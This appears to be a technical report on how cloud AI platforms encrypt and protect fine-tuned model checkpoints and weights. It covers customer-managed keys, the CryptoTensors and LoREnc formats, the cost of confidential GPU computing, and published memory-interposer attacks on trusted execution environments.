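The temporary disk on each training machine has weaker protection. Customers may use it to stage training data, but Microsoft encrypts it only if the customer created the workspace with a setting for "high business impact" data. This encryption uses Microsoft's key. Customers can't add the setting later, and if the subscription has already had a training cluster, they must also ask Microsoft support to turn on the encryption. The setting also makes Azure clean the disk between jobs.

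The same rules apply to managed serving machines, so a copy of a finished model could also be stored on an unencrypted disk. None of the other providers describes leaving a disk unencrypted by default.

Each workspace has a service identity that reads and writes the tenant's data, and Microsoft gives that identity access to every key in the vault associated with the workspace. If the tenant keeps its wrapping key in that vault, anyone who steals the identity can get the files and decrypt them. The tenant can avoid this by keeping the key in a different vault with narrower permissions.

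### How Fireworks encrypts a checkpoint

SageMaker and Azure rely on the storage service to encrypt finished models. For customers who bring their own key, Fireworks AI encrypts the model file before it reaches storage, so someone who steals a storage credential gets only ciphertext.

The customer creates a wrapping key at Amazon, Google or Microsoft and gives Fireworks permission only to encrypt and decrypt with it. In this setup, called envelope encryption, a new data key encrypts each dataset or checkpoint using AES-256-GCM, which also detects tampering. The wrapping key encrypts the data key, and Fireworks stores the data key only in that encrypted form. The customer's upload tool encrypts training data before it leaves the customer's machines. The web upload page can't do this yet, so Fireworks doesn't support the page for accounts that use this setup.

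If the customer revokes access, new jobs fail at once, and running jobs fail when the five-minute cache of unwrapped keys expires.

In July 2026, Fireworks customers could use only Amazon's key service, and only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. By August, Fireworks had added the other two clouds' key services and two more training methods. But the customer's key still covered only datasets and intermediate checkpoints in jobs that train LoRA adapters. Fireworks listed encryption of the final weights as "coming soon".

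Fireworks AI's *Data security* says that the company encrypts all stored models and adapters, but not whose keys it uses. That is a large gap for a tenant worried about theft. Fireworks AI also keeps intermediate checkpoints for 30 days unless the customer asks it to delete them sooner. A job's last intermediate checkpoint may be almost identical to the finished adapter, so an attacker who can read the adapter has little need for the checkpoint.

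Fireworks tells customers that training machines process their data as plaintext in memory, which it calls "inherent to training a model on it". Google likewise says that customer-managed keys don't cover data in memory.

### What a thief could do with a provider's identity

Fireworks AI uses a single Google-issued identity to reach all its customers' Amazon keys. Each time, it presents a short-lived token that names one customer's Fireworks account, and that customer's cloud rejects tokens that name any other account. According to the company's July description, the customer's own infrastructure therefore blocks access across tenants.

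That holds for a stolen token, which would work for one customer until it expired. We can only infer from the published design what an attacker could do with the identity itself, but the question is pressing after the October 2026 intrusions at Fireworks. Fireworks's software serves every customer from the same identity, so it has to obtain tokens for all of them. An attacker in full control of that identity could presumably do the same, and each customer's cloud would receive a genuine token with the right account on it. In the 1,000-tenant example, all the customers who use this feature would therefore be exposed, even though their keys are separate.

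The attacker would also need the encrypted files, the wrapped data keys and the details of each customer's key, all of which Fireworks has to store. Fireworks may restrict which of its programs can request tokens, and for which accounts, but its documentation doesn't describe such limits. The customer would still be better off than if Fireworks held the key, because the customer would have its own log and could revoke access itself.

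OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management has much the same weakness, if the inference is right. OpenAI publishes one identity for each of the four clouds it supports, and all customers on a cloud grant access to the same one. On Amazon's cloud, OpenAI also sends an identifier when it requests access. Such identifiers help prevent confused-deputy attacks, but OpenAI has to know them, so an attacker with deep enough access to its systems might obtain them too.

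Google gives each customer project its own service account, and the customer grants that account permission to use the key. Someone who stole one of these accounts could use only the keys granted to that project. But Google manages all the accounts, and its documentation does not show how it separates them internally.

Old access permissions add to the exposure. Fireworks AI has also let customers keep datasets in their own buckets and give it permission to read them. It warns that those permissions stay active until the customer removes them, even after the last job has finished.

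### How quickly a tenant can cut off access

Revocation takes about five minutes at Fireworks and up to an hour at OpenAI, which keeps unwrapped data keys in memory and rechecks them hourly with the customer's key service, according to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*. Microsoft says that revoking a storage account's key usually takes an hour. Revocation this slow would not stop a thief who was already reading decrypted files, since even a large checkpoint can take only minutes to copy.

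Revoking a key can also stop a model from running. Google automatically takes a deployed model out of service if the customer disables the model's key, so the weights don't stay loaded. According to OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle*, customers can no longer use their earlier fine-tuned models once the cached keys expire. This suggests that the customer's key protects the weights or something needed to load them.

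Revoking a key may be hard to reverse. OpenAI tells ChatGPT Enterprise customers not to test revocation on a live workspace, because they would permanently lose the data in it, and it offers no way to move existing data off a customer's key. Fireworks says that access resumes when the customer re-enables the key, but warns elsewhere in the same instructions that disabling a key makes the data permanently unrecoverable. These statements conflict, and a customer should find out which is true before an emergency.

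### What documentation can't show

Manuals are good evidence of a platform's design and defaults, but they can't show whether the live systems match, and they can be outdated or inconsistent. In September 2026 Fireworks still had a page saying that it offered no customer-managed keys, weeks after publishing instructions for using them. OpenAI's technical FAQ says in one place that the company replaces data keys every 24 hours and in another that it does so about every 60 minutes. Microsoft's two guides disagree on whether the "high business impact" setting changes the encryption of a training machine's operating-system disk.

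A customer can check some of this. Fireworks suggests running a small fine-tuning job and looking for the encryption and decryption calls in the customer's own log. That would confirm that Fireworks uses the key, but not that every copy of the checkpoint is unreadable without it.

### How many customers use their own keys

Few organisations set up customer-managed keys for AI services, according to the available figures. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* draws on data that Orca's product collected from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Depending on the service, between 87% and 98% of those using AI services had not set up customer-managed keys. The figure was 98.4% for SageMaker notebooks, 94.8% for models on Vertex AI and 91.6% for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. A broader measure for Vertex AI had fallen from 98% in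 Orca's 2024 report to 92.9%.

Orca sells cloud security, so its customers may be more careful than most. Its highest figure is for notebooks, but finished models are usually kept in storage buckets, where the share could be different. Orca is also inconsistent about whether it counted organisations or individual notebooks.

The headline claim in Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026), that encryption is "effectively absent across all clouds", is wrong. The same passage acknowledges that the customers it describes rely on their providers' default encryption, and the article points out that they lack control of the key.

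Use of customers' own keys looks more common across cloud computing in general. In a 2025 survey by the security company Thales, 28% of respondents used "bring your own key" arrangements, according to Virtualization Review's *AI Security Spend Surges but Most Cloud Data Unencrypted Thales Warns* (2025). Both sets of figures can be right, because a company can hold the key to its payroll database without setting one for its AI notebooks.

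In the same survey, the average share of cloud data that was encrypted was only 45%. This is hard to reconcile with storage services that encrypt everything by default, so some respondents may have counted only the data they had encrypted themselves.

Uptake may be lower still on the specialised platforms, because a customer has to ask staff to register its key at Fireworks and needs a policy exception at W&B.

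## Encrypted checkpoint files: design and measured cost

An owner can avoid relying on the storage service by encrypting a checkpoint before storing it. Every copy, including forgotten ones in backups and staging folders, then stays unreadable without the key. A file format designed for this stores the wrapped data keys and the location of the wrapping key inside the file, so a permitted loader can open any copy.

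### How AES-GCM protects a file

An attacker who can't read a file may still be able to change it. *Authenticated encryption* hides the data and also detects changes. The most common form is AES-GCM, which Fireworks AI uses for customers who bring their own key. It takes a key K, a message M, a label A that stays readable, and a *nonce* N, a number that must never repeat under the same key. It produces ciphertext C and a 16-byte tag T:

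(C, T) = Enc(K, N, M; A).

AES turns the key, the nonce and a running counter into a stream of random-looking bits. GCM flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1 (XOR). If GCM did only this, an attacker could reverse the sign of chosen weights without knowing the key, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext would flip the same bit of the decrypted message. The tag, a checksum over the ciphertext and the label that only someone with the key can compute, prevents this because decryption fails if the ciphertext or label has changed.

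Repeating a nonce is disastrous, because the two messages then share a stream, which cancels out:

C₁ XOR C₂ = M₁ XOR M₂.

If a platform made this mistake with a public base model and a tenant's fine-tuned version of it, anyone with both ciphertexts and the public model could compute the tenant's weights exactly.

NIST Special Publication 800-38D, which specifies GCM, sets two limits that matter for large files. The counter has 32 bits, so one nonce covers just under 2³² blocks of 16 bytes, or just under 64 GiB. Software that picks 12-byte nonces at random may encrypt at most 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) under one key, which keeps the chance of a repeated nonce below one in four billion.

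### Splitting a 140 GB checkpoint

Since 64 GiB is about 68.7 GB, a 140 GB checkpoint needs at least three pieces. Much smaller pieces are more practical because a loader shouldn't use decrypted data until it has checked the piece's tag. With 64 GiB pieces, it would have to process all 64 GiB before using any of it. Small pieces also let several processor cores work at once.

Splitting the 140,000,000,000-byte checkpoint into pieces of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes) gives 2,087 pieces, including a partial last one. Each piece needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, which add 58,436 bytes across all the pieces.

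| Piece size | Pieces in 140 GB | Added bytes | Checkpoints per key at the random-nonce limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 133,515 | 3.7 MB | about 32,000 |
| 64 MiB | 2,087 | 58 KB | about 2 million |
| 1 GiB | 131 | 3.7 KB | about 33 million |

The last column stops mattering if the platform follows Google's advice and uses a new data key for every write.

A valid tag shows that nobody has altered a piece, but not that the piece is in the right place. An attacker could swap two pieces, or drop the end of the file, and every remaining tag would still be valid. To detect this, the software can include the position in each piece's label, for example "checkpoint 7, piece 12 of 2,087". A piece in the wrong position then fails to decrypt, and a loader that never reaches piece 2,087 can report that the file is incomplete. The owner can instead sign a list of every piece's position and tag.

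### CryptoTensors

Safetensors, a widely used format for model files from Hugging Face, replaced an older format that can run code when loaded. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each *tensor*, a block of numbers such as one weight matrix. A loader can read the header and fetch only the tensors it needs.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the file's header readable and encrypts each tensor separately, rather than encrypting the whole file. Each tensor has its own random data key, and the encryption normally uses AES-GCM. A master key encrypts, or wraps, the data keys. The header stores the wrapped keys, nonces and tags, along with rules on who may open the file, and the owner signs the header.

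The encrypted tensors are the same size as the originals, so their positions don't change. The header grows by about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, which comes to 178 KB for a model with 32 billion parameters. Each tensor is encrypted as one piece, and tensors are normally far below the 64 GiB limit. Swapped tensors fail to decrypt because their keys differ, and the signed header shows where the file should end.

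Loading works as follows:

1. The loader reads the header. If the header lists no keys, the loader treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
2. It fetches the key for checking the signature from the place named in the header, and verifies the header.
3. It checks the file's local rules, which may concern the device or an attestation report.
4. It gets the master key from a local file or from a *key broker*, a service that releases keys to callers who meet its conditions. The broker receives the header and measurements of the machine, and checks the signature and the rules before it sends the key.
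5. It decrypts each tensor when the program first uses it, and keeps the readable copy in memory.

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete file and any tools, but no keys. They trust the broker and leave its protection out of scope. Their format therefore protects against someone who steals disks or storage credentials, but not against someone who can read a serving machine's memory.

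Unlike a key management service, the broker hands over the master key itself. A machine that has received the master key can open every file encrypted under it, without further requests that would appear in a log. An owner should therefore use a different master key for each tenant, and preferably for each model. Using a separate key for each tensor doesn't limit this access, because the master key decrypts all the tensor keys.

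If the loader in step 2 trusts whatever key the header points to, an attacker could replace the whole file with a different model signed with the attacker's own key. The format can include certificates that link the key to a known owner, but the loader must require them. The readable header also exposes the names and shapes of the tensors, which reveal much of the model's architecture.

### What encryption costs in time

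Zhu and colleagues tested a prototype on six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on a server with 512 GB of memory and an ordinary hard disk. They compared fully encrypted files with unencrypted Safetensors files, including in Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running models. The table gives times in seconds, with the unencrypted time first. The saving times are for PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

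| Model | Saving | Loading in Transformers | Loading in vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.1 → 3.4 | 1.2 → 2.7 | 0.3 → 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.2 → 37.7 | 4.6 → 25.6 | 1.7 → 27.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 → 70.2 | 9.6 → 50.2 | 3.1 → 61.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 → 150.4 | 21.2 → 107.7 | 7.6 → 111.9 |

Zhu and colleagues put the average slowdown in loading models into vLLM at about eight times, but their figures for the six models average about 13. The slowdown affects only start-up, and once the model was in memory, vLLM generated text at the same speed to within 3%. For the largest model, encryption lengthened the whole start from 226 seconds to 330. This is a much smaller proportional increase than in loading alone, because vLLM needed another 218 seconds after loading before it produced its first word.

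Decryption accounts for little of the extra loading time. Loading one encrypted tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055. Copying the data and converting it for Python took nearly all the rest. At that decryption speed, about 5.6 GB per second, decrypting a 140 GB checkpoint would take 25 seconds. If the prototype's total overhead in vLLM grew in proportion to file size, the same checkpoint would take nearly four minutes longer to load than an unencrypted one.

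The baseline is also unusually fast. In one test, the server read the unencrypted 32-billion-parameter model, about 65 GB, in 1.6 seconds. No hard disk can do that, so the file was almost certainly already in the server's memory from an earlier run. On a hosted platform, a new serving machine often has to fetch the file over a network. A 10-gigabit line delivers 1.25 GB per second, less than a quarter of the measured decryption speed, so a loader that decrypted the file while downloading it could avoid most of the added loading time.

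These timings probably leave out the key broker. Zhu and colleagues describe it, but leave a demonstration with a remote broker to future work.

Zhu and colleagues timed the encryption of finished models, not the repeated saves of a training job, so the time for training checkpoints has to be estimated. Their prototype encrypted about 6.8 GB per second. At that rate, one process would need 144 seconds to encrypt the full 980 GB training checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model. If 64 machines each saved an equal share, each would need 2.3 seconds, or about 17 seconds with the prototype's extra copying. A job that pauses every half hour to save would therefore lose between 0.1% and 1% of its training time. Jobs that upload checkpoints in the background would lose less.

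Memory may be the tighter constraint. Saving an encrypted file raised the prototype's peak memory use by about half, and a training machine that already keeps checkpoints in memory may not have enough free memory for that.

CoreWeave's Tensorizer, a format for loading models quickly from cloud storage, can encrypt a model in chunks. Zhu and colleagues criticise its limited key management and custom format, but did not compare its speed with that of their own format. Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML also run encrypted models, but only in particular formats and with their own software.

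### Encrypting only part of a model

An owner could shorten saving by encrypting only some of the tensors. In CryptoTensors, encrypting a random 10% of them made saving take only about 5% longer. But Zhu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could repair the model by training replacements for the encrypted tensors. The unencrypted tensors also have no authentication tags, and the signature covers only the header, so someone could apparently change those weights undetected.

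Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, did test such repairs. Their method is for models on phones, where decrypting the whole model into memory is impractical. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices in order of size. LoREnc removes the few largest terms, L, and stores the remainder openly:

W̃ = W − L.

It then adds L to the weights of each authorised adapter, and splits the strongest part of the result off as a key, K, which stays in protected hardware. The phone adds the pieces together as it runs the model. If BA is the original adapter and B′A′ the part stored openly, then

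W̃ + B′A′ + K = W + BA,

so an authorised user gets the original results, apart from rounding errors.

Removing four terms from an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix hides the equivalent of 65,536 numbers, about a thousandth of the total. Yet without the removed terms, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 stopped producing recognisable pictures, and GPT-2 repeated the same few characters. On a phone, the part of the image generator that fitted in memory ran 0.2% slower for authorised users.

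Ahn and colleagues then tried to repair the image generator by fine-tuning it, and tracked its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. The original model scored 0.267 and the protected one 0.118. After one pass through 1,000 training images the protected model reached 0.159, and after 100,000 it reached 0.231. The larger set recovered about three-quarters of the lost score, though Ahn and colleagues call the result far below the original. Removing 64 terms instead of four limited the recovered score to 0.187, but made the phone 28% slower.

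Ahn and colleagues claim only that LoREnc in practice resists known methods of recovering weights, not that it provides cryptographic secrecy. AES ciphertext is useless without the key, however much similar data the attacker has, but LoREnc leaves nearly all the model's information unencrypted, and an attacker can learn a substitute for the rest. Ahn and colleagues' proof shows only that removing the largest terms changes the weight matrix as much as possible, not that the output becomes useless. When they removed four terms from Sana-0.6B, a smaller image generator, dogs and aeroplanes were still recognisable in its images.

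LoREnc adds little on a hosted platform, because the platform has the resources to decrypt whole files. It would protect a tenant like the clinic especially poorly if the tenant's base model is public, because anyone could work out the missing terms from the public weights. That would probably expose most of the adapter too.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. But both now plan to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

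Nothing public suggests that anyone can now read a checkpoint encrypted with AES. The recommended remedy, switching to the post-quantum standards, suggests that the weakness is not in AES, because those standards replace methods for exchanging keys and signing data and would not repair AES. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) examined which methods the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for. He infers that the weakness probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for key exchange and signatures. This is an informed guess that neither company has confirmed.

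AI has also helped to attack AES directly, with much less effect. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a better attack on a shortened version of the cipher. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack covers seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, the variant with the shortest key, and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous attack but still impractical. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, sees no threat to AES and considers it more significant that the model found nothing stronger.

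An encrypted checkpoint can still be exposed through the methods used to send or wrap its data key. If the connection that carries unwrapped data keys to a serving machine uses a weak key exchange, someone who recorded the traffic could later recover a data key and decrypt a stolen copy of the file. Some systems also wrap data keys with a public-key method, and anyone who broke that method could unwrap the key stored beside the checkpoint.

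CryptoTensors is exposed in a different way, because the prototype signs headers with Ed25519, one of the methods Valsorda considers suspect. Forging a signature would not decrypt any tensors. But the header contains the rules that the key broker applies, so an attacker who forged a signature could loosen them. A broker that relied on those rules alone would then release the master key.

An encrypted checkpoint copied today may be decrypted later. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt in the future. A thief who has both the checkpoint and its wrapped data key could also decrypt it later by more ordinary means, such as a stolen service identity that is allowed to use the wrapping key.

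The owner can't recall the stolen files, but can close off that second route by re-encrypting the remaining copies under a new wrapping key and destroying the old one. Rotating the key may not be enough, because key services commonly keep old versions to open old files. Destroying the key doesn't help against a thief who can break the wrapping. The harm from a delayed theft depends on what the file contains. A general-purpose model may be obsolete within a few years, but any patient records that can be recovered from the clinic's model will still be sensitive.

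## Protecting weights while they are in use

In practice, weights have to be readable in GPU memory while a model runs. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are often too slow for language models, as Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

Data can also remain in GPU memory after a program ends. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered a language model's responses from GPU memory that another program had used. Wiping memory between users prevents this kind of leak, but it doesn't stop an operator from reading the memory while the model is running, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

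### From a signed report to decrypted weights

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory under a key that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive. Intel's older SGX does something similar for a single application.

A GPU has its own memory, which needs separate protection. NVIDIA first offered this with the H100 generation. NVIDIA publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design from patents, driver code and experiments in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The key release in the steps below follows an exchange that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

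1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware. It combines its built-in secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second key, the *attestation key*.
3. A program in the tenant's virtual machine, the verifier, traces the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA. It also asks NVIDIA whether any of them has been revoked.
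4. The GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA.
5. The virtual machine asks the key broker for a single-use challenge. It returns signed reports from the processor and the GPU, tied to that challenge, to the software that is running and to a fresh public key.
6. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates and the challenge, which stops anyone from reusing an old report. If everything matches, it encrypts the checkpoint's key so that only this virtual machine can open it.
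7. The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint in its protected memory. It then encrypts the weights again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving program may be able to read the weights from inside the virtual machine, where none of this protection applies.

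Gu and colleagues found that the GPU holds the weights in its memory as plaintext, behind a firewall that blocks the host, and Jain and colleagues say the same. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights are encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and did not audit security, so their account is less reliable.

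Gu and colleagues also looked for gaps in that firewall by reading every address in the H100's control registers from the host. The share of addresses that returned a value fell from 7.9% with protection off to 0.02% with it on, but that still left 1,042 readable addresses whose function NVIDIA doesn't document.

Gu and colleagues also found leaks in the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The contents of the GPU's control messages were encrypted, but their labels were readable, and a hostile host could alter the labels to reorder, repeat or drop commands. How long some transfers took also gave some indication of their size. These leaks did not reveal weights, but the researchers could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use to move data, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

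*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that on servers with several GPUs, the operator's software decides which GPUs can exchange data over the fast links between them, and a tenant can't verify that software or its routing tables. Yin and Wang tested NVIDIA's B300, whose links encrypt the traffic, but the tenant still has to trust the operator to route it correctly.

### What protection costs when running a model

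Three studies each compared the same models with protection on and off, using Intel processors: Asad and Grunseid; Yin and Wang; and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The table gives the loss in throughput, which is the amount of text or number of requests handled per second. The B200 and B300 are newer than the H100.

| Hardware | Model and conditions | Throughput lost | Source |
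|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
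| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, light load | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 28% | Yin and Wang |

Wang and colleagues at Mozilla report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%. Their figures differ from the table's because they divide by the slower speed, while the table divides by the normal speed. Their users would also have waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer.

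The other two teams work at companies involved in confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Phala, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. Yin and Wang's B300 results also come from single runs. But both teams published unfavorable figures as well as favorable ones, and they agree on what causes the overhead.

Protection hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Transfers between the processor and the GPU slow down much more, because each has to pass through encryption and a shared buffer. The speed of copying data to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB per second.

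Asad and Grunseid traced one slowdown almost exactly. Submitting a piece of work to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 with it off, a difference of 12.25. A serving program running Qwen3.5-9B made about 185 such submissions for each step of text generation, so the expected delay per step was

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

The measured time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which matches. The delay matters less when each step serves more users, because the GPU does more work per submission. Software can also record a sequence of submissions and send them as one. In a synthetic test, this cut the time with protection on from 2.4 to 1.04 times normal.

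Yin and Wang found a different bottleneck on the same connection. The serving program vLLM normally overlaps small copies with preparation for the next step. With protection on, the copies queue instead, so the program incurs the overhead of overlapping without the benefit. Turning off the overlap feature with protection still on raised the speed of Qwen3.6-27B from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 4,522 for the unprotected default. A platform that turns on confidential computing and changes nothing else may therefore lose far more speed than it needs to.

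The loss of throughput also depends on the length of the answers. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long but only about 1% when they were 2,048. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the question, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more output.

Loading a model can be much slower than running it. The 59 GiB checkpoint of GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300 with the standard loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by setting up eight parallel channels in advance. Without a similar method, customers of a platform that starts machines on demand would wait nearly five minutes for each new copy of the model.

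### Training on several GPUs

During training, GPUs repeatedly exchange the gradients they have calculated, and protected GPUs have to encrypt every exchange. Early estimates of the slowdown were high. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training steps on four protected GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

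They explain the slowdown by counting operations. If n GPUs pass data around a ring, each has to encrypt or decrypt 4(n − 1) times per exchange. With k exchanges in a training step, the total for each GPU is

4k(n − 1).

GPT-2-XL made 142 exchanges per step, so each of the four GPUs performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. Grouping the data into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown to about three times.

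Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own software because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid later measured the real feature on eight B200s and found a far smaller slowdown. Training steps took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for one with about 43 billion. At those rates, a week-long job would take about 18 to 22 hours more.

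Using 8-bit numbers for the calculations raised the penalty to 24%. The calculations became faster, but the GPUs still had to exchange the same data, so encryption took up a larger share of each step.

These figures apply to a single server. Protected mode on the B200 blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data going to another server has to pass through the processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this detour, and the overhead of protecting a training run across many servers could be considerably higher.

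### Attacks through the memory slots

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All three exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. AES-GCM, the usual cipher for stored checkpoints, uses a fresh nonce each time. Memory encryption on these processors depends only on the key, the address and the data:

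C = Enc(K, address, data).

Under deterministic memory encryption, writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can't read the data directly, but can recognise when a value repeats at an address.

In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used an interposer that only observes memory traffic. According to Intel, they built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to likely values, and the method can expose Intel SGX attestation keys. It works on DDR4, an older type of server memory.

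A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a DDR4 interposer that behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to ones the attacker controls, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. It let the team read and change SGX-protected memory, and AMD's SEV-SNP was also vulnerable. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM devices at between $50 and $1,000.

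TEE.fail, a later attack by the WireTap researchers, extends their method to DDR5 memory, which newer servers use, with equipment costing under $1,000. Besides physical access, the attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An outsider might struggle to get both, but a dishonest operator could already have them. The researchers extracted keys protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). With those keys, an attacker could run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs with no protection while still passing attestation.

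Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than reading one machine's memory, because the thief can use the key to sign a false report that an ordinary computer is a protected one. If the key broker accepts any genuine chip, it may then send the checkpoint's key to the thief's computer. The thief could get an attestation key without touching the platform's servers, by buying a suitable server and extracting its key. To read a tenant's model, the thief would still need the encrypted checkpoint and a way to reach the broker.

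Neither Intel nor AMD treats these as flaws to be fixed. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that such physical attacks are outside what the companies' products are designed to stop, and AMD's adds that the company plans no mitigations. In its reply to Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a memory-encryption feature on some processors that can add protection, and urged customers to secure their machines physically. The researchers behind that attack told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix it.

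Little had changed by September 2026. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proper fix requires a change to the encryption hardware inside the processor. An older consumer version of SGX varied its encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their machines, in addition to the chip's signature. That should stop a thief with a server at home, but probably not an employee who can fit an interposer inside an approved data centre.

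*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs only software, not physical access. A flaw in the way the chip's security processor decrypts firmware let the researchers run their own code on that processor and extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An update could block this attack, but the secret is stored in fuses and presumably can't be changed, so a stolen copy would remain usable.

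None of these attacks read weights from GPU memory. The H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU, with no slot for an interposer. NVIDIA excludes attacks that open the package from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, so a successful attack of this kind would expose them.

### Releasing keys to a customer's own machines

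Some AI developers want to supply models to customers who insist on running them on their own infrastructure. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a proposed standard for this, the *Weight Custody Manifest*. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. The developer can also withdraw access.

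OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration shows much less, as Pogorelec points out. It runs the key broker and the model's software in one ordinary program, with invented hardware reports and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use invented reports, and they skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. A developer whose code passes them knows the logic works, but still has to test the hardware separately.

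A valid signature also can't show whether someone has stolen the key that made it. This matters more here than on a hosted platform, because the possible thief is the customer, who may keep the server in its own building. A customer with an interposer and control of the operating system would have what TEE.fail requires. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

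### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM is a cheaper defence that needs no special hardware. It makes a raw copy of GPU memory hard to reassemble, though the weights themselves stay unencrypted. Serving software normally places a model's layers in long, continuous stretches of memory, in the order they run. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2 MB pages. It also fills the connection to the GPU with dummy traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

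CloakLM is designed to protect against an attacker who can see raw memory or traffic but doesn't control the serving machine. Someone who takes over that machine's operating system can read the map of where everything is, so CloakLM doesn't protect against a malicious platform operator who controls the host.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model from a memory dump in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. They also simulated an attack that eavesdrops on the connection, using a small image classifier. The attacker's copy was right about 90% of the time without CloakLM and about 50% with it, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers.

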